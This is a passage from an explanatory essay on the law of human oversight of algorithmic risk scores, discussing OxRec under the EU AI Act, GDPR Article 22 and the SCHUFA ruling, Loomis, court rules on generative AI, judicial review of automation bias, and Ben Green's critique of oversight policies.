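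They take the other objection more seriously. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers chose the factors and how they would combine, and the computer estimated only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, such as an unusually high risk among young people with many convictions. If inference requires that kind of discovery, OxRec is not AI. But spam filters often use a method about as simple as OxRec's, and computer scientists call it machine learning, so the name seems to depend partly on who is using the method.

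The scholars consider both a broad and a narrow reading defensible, and expect the EU's Court of Justice to decide. A broad reading could extend the AI Act to ordinary statistics, with consequences for schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists reoffending predictions as high-risk.

The scholars are more critical of how the Inspectorate treated the three tools for sexual offences. The Inspectorate decided that these were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules. The scholars reply that the exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for programs that carry out simple instructions, such as finding every customer who bought a product last month. The three tools also rest on statistical research, so it is hard to see why having a computer estimate the weights should determine whether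 a tool counts as AI.

How a formula was made matters very little for human oversight. A probation officer can rely too heavily on a score added up from whole points as easily as on the output of a Cox regression. Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the definition, because officials wrote the rule themselves. A legal duty that depends on how a formula was made will miss some of the systems in which people most need protection.

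The officer's role also affects whether the Act permits OxRec at all. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling. The Inspectorate found that OxRec appears at first to fit the ban, but falls outside it because an officer makes the final assessment and uses other information. Adding a person can therefore make a banned use permitted, even though it can't take a tool out of the high-risk category. OxRec's legality depends heavily on the officer's independence, but nobody recorded what officers thought before they saw the score.

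### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018, whether or not a tool is AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar limit for police and prosecutors who handle data for criminal cases.

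An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result. The Dutch data protection authority advises that the official's involvement counts only if they can judge whether the result is right in the particular case. That means knowing how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The Inspectorate cited this advice when it found that probation officers had not learned enough about OxRec to recognise when it was less reliable.

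The Court of Justice made the limit harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might not have been able to get an explanation of the score. The agency would not have had to explain it because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know the method.

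A reoffending score passes between organisations in much the same way, but it's uncertain whether the ruling would apply to OxRec. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Probation officers departed from OxRec more often, and judges then made their own decisions. The ruling is still useful because it makes a score's influence in practice relevant, not just whether somebody signed the decision. That influence would be difficult to prove, for the same reasons that agreement rates are hard to interpret.

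### *Loomis* and written warnings

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

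The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers behind the score, which came from public records and from what he had told the interviewer. Checking the answers wouldn't have helped with a fault like OxRec's, where the score was miscalculated from correct answers.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. The court also required the report containing the score to warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants as high risk too often, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

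The last warning shows the weakness of the approach, because a judge who reads that a tool lacks local validation cannot validate it from the bench. The court could instead have barred the scores until the state had completed a local validation study. The duty to give other reasons is more useful, because it makes the judge look at the rest of the file. But a judge influenced by a score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence, and an appeal court would have trouble telling whether those reasons actually led to it. The sentencing judge in *Loomis* said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

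### Rules for courts that use language models

The federal judiciary's administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, around the time of the faulty rulings in Mississippi and New Jersey. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. It advises them to review and independently verify anything AI produces, and to consider whether to disclose its use. Individual courts are left to write their own policies, which may explain why about a quarter of the federal judges surveyed that December still had no official policy in chambers.

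California's rules for its state courts are more definite. A rule that took effect in September 2025 required every court that allowed generative AI to adopt a policy by mid-December. The policy must tell users to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct mistakes, and must keep confidential information out of public systems. A parallel standard recommends similar precautions for judges' work on cases but does not require them. The requirements are therefore strictest for administrative work, where a mistake is less likely to decide someone's case.

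In January 2026, the state Senate passed SB 574, which would bar lawyers from filing any citation they had not personally read and verified, and bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decisions to generative AI. Requiring lawyers to read each case should catch more errors than a general duty to verify, but it is hard to tell from a filing whether the lawyer read the cases.

These rules make reviewers responsible for checking, which gives them a reason to check but doesn't make subtle errors easier to see. None of them requires anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

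### How English courts might respond

In England, a person can ask a court to rule on whether a public body made a decision lawfully, which is called judicial review. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) argues that the existing principles could cover an official's automation bias, although courts had not yet applied them that way.

Suppose a benefits official ignores a doctor's letter in the file and refuses a claim because the software flags it as high risk. The claimant could argue that the official failed to take account of a relevant consideration. An official who follows every flag without thinking could be fettering their discretion, which means giving up a judgement that the law requires them to make. An official who never looks into the facts behind the flag may breach the duty of inquiry. If the official uses a score designed for a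 different kind of decision, the claimant could argue that the score was irrelevant.

The case of the doctor's letter is the easiest to win, because the claimant can point to the missing evidence without proving why the official ignored it. A case that depends on showing automation bias itself is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that sorts cases by risk, where every case it marks as high risk ends in refusal. Officials rarely admit to following the computer, so the claimant would need data on many decisions, which the government may not have collected or published.

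Even a complete set of decisions might not be enough, because a high agreement rate does not prove that officials deferred to the flags. A better test would compare claims just above and just below the cut-off for a flag, as Stevenson and Doleac did with sentences in Virginia. Few claimants could pay for that analysis. If a court did find a decision unlawful, it would normally send the claim back to be decided again, possibly by an official using the same software.

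### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these rest on a mistaken assumption that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared this assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that training, explanations and a right to override do not reliably fix the problem.

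Green's second objection is that these policies can make matters worse. An agency can answer concerns about a flawed tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. This makes the tool look safer than it is and shifts blame from the agency and the developer to a front-line worker who had little chance of finding the fault. OxRec fits this description fairly well. The service stressed that officers could depart from the score, and the tool falls outside the Act's ban because of the officers' role.

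Green proposes instead that agencies should have to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it. The burden would fall on the agency rather than on a defendant who has to prove afterwards that something went wrong.

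People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Hotline staff in Allegheny County protected many families from scores that were too low, and the judge in Dane County made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. But the staff and the judge had information that their tools lacked, and neither result shows that people can detect a fault in the calculation. Green's demand for evidence is a good response to this variation because it would require an agency to find out what its own reviewers can catch.

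Requiring proof in advance would still miss some errors. A review panel might well have accepted OxRec's Dutch validation study, which did not cover the faulty software. Agencies would have to supply proof for the software that officers actually use.

Keeping a tool out until its owner has proved that it works also has a downside. Judges without scores make mistakes too, and they aren't asked to validate their decisions with a study. In the large American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm more often. A fair test would compare the tool and its reviewer with what the court does now, not with perfect decisions.

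### What a human decision-maker is for

Having a person decide protects defendants in ways other than catching errors. A defendant can speak to a judge, who has to listen, give reasons and answer to a higher court. These protections matter even if the judge is no better than the software at predicting crime. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be subject to judgment. A judge, unlike software, could one day be a defendant and knows what a prison sentence would mean.

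This is a strong argument against letting an accurate tool decide alone. Robodebt shows what people lose when they can dispute a debt only through an online form. Talking to an official who could stop the debt would have been valuable even if that official knew nothing about income averaging.

The reply works less well as a defence of current oversight rules. A judge can give sincere and detailed reasons for a sentence that rests partly on a wrong score. The defendant can speak at the hearing but will not know to object to a swapped formula. It would also be unfair to hold the judge accountable for that error, since the people who wrote and approved the software were the ones who could have prevented it.

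Green's proposal is compatible with the case for a human judge. A court could keep the hearing, the judge's reasons and the appeal, and still refuse to use the software's score until the agency has shown that the software works. The agency would then be responsible for the calculation, while the judge would be responsible for the decision.
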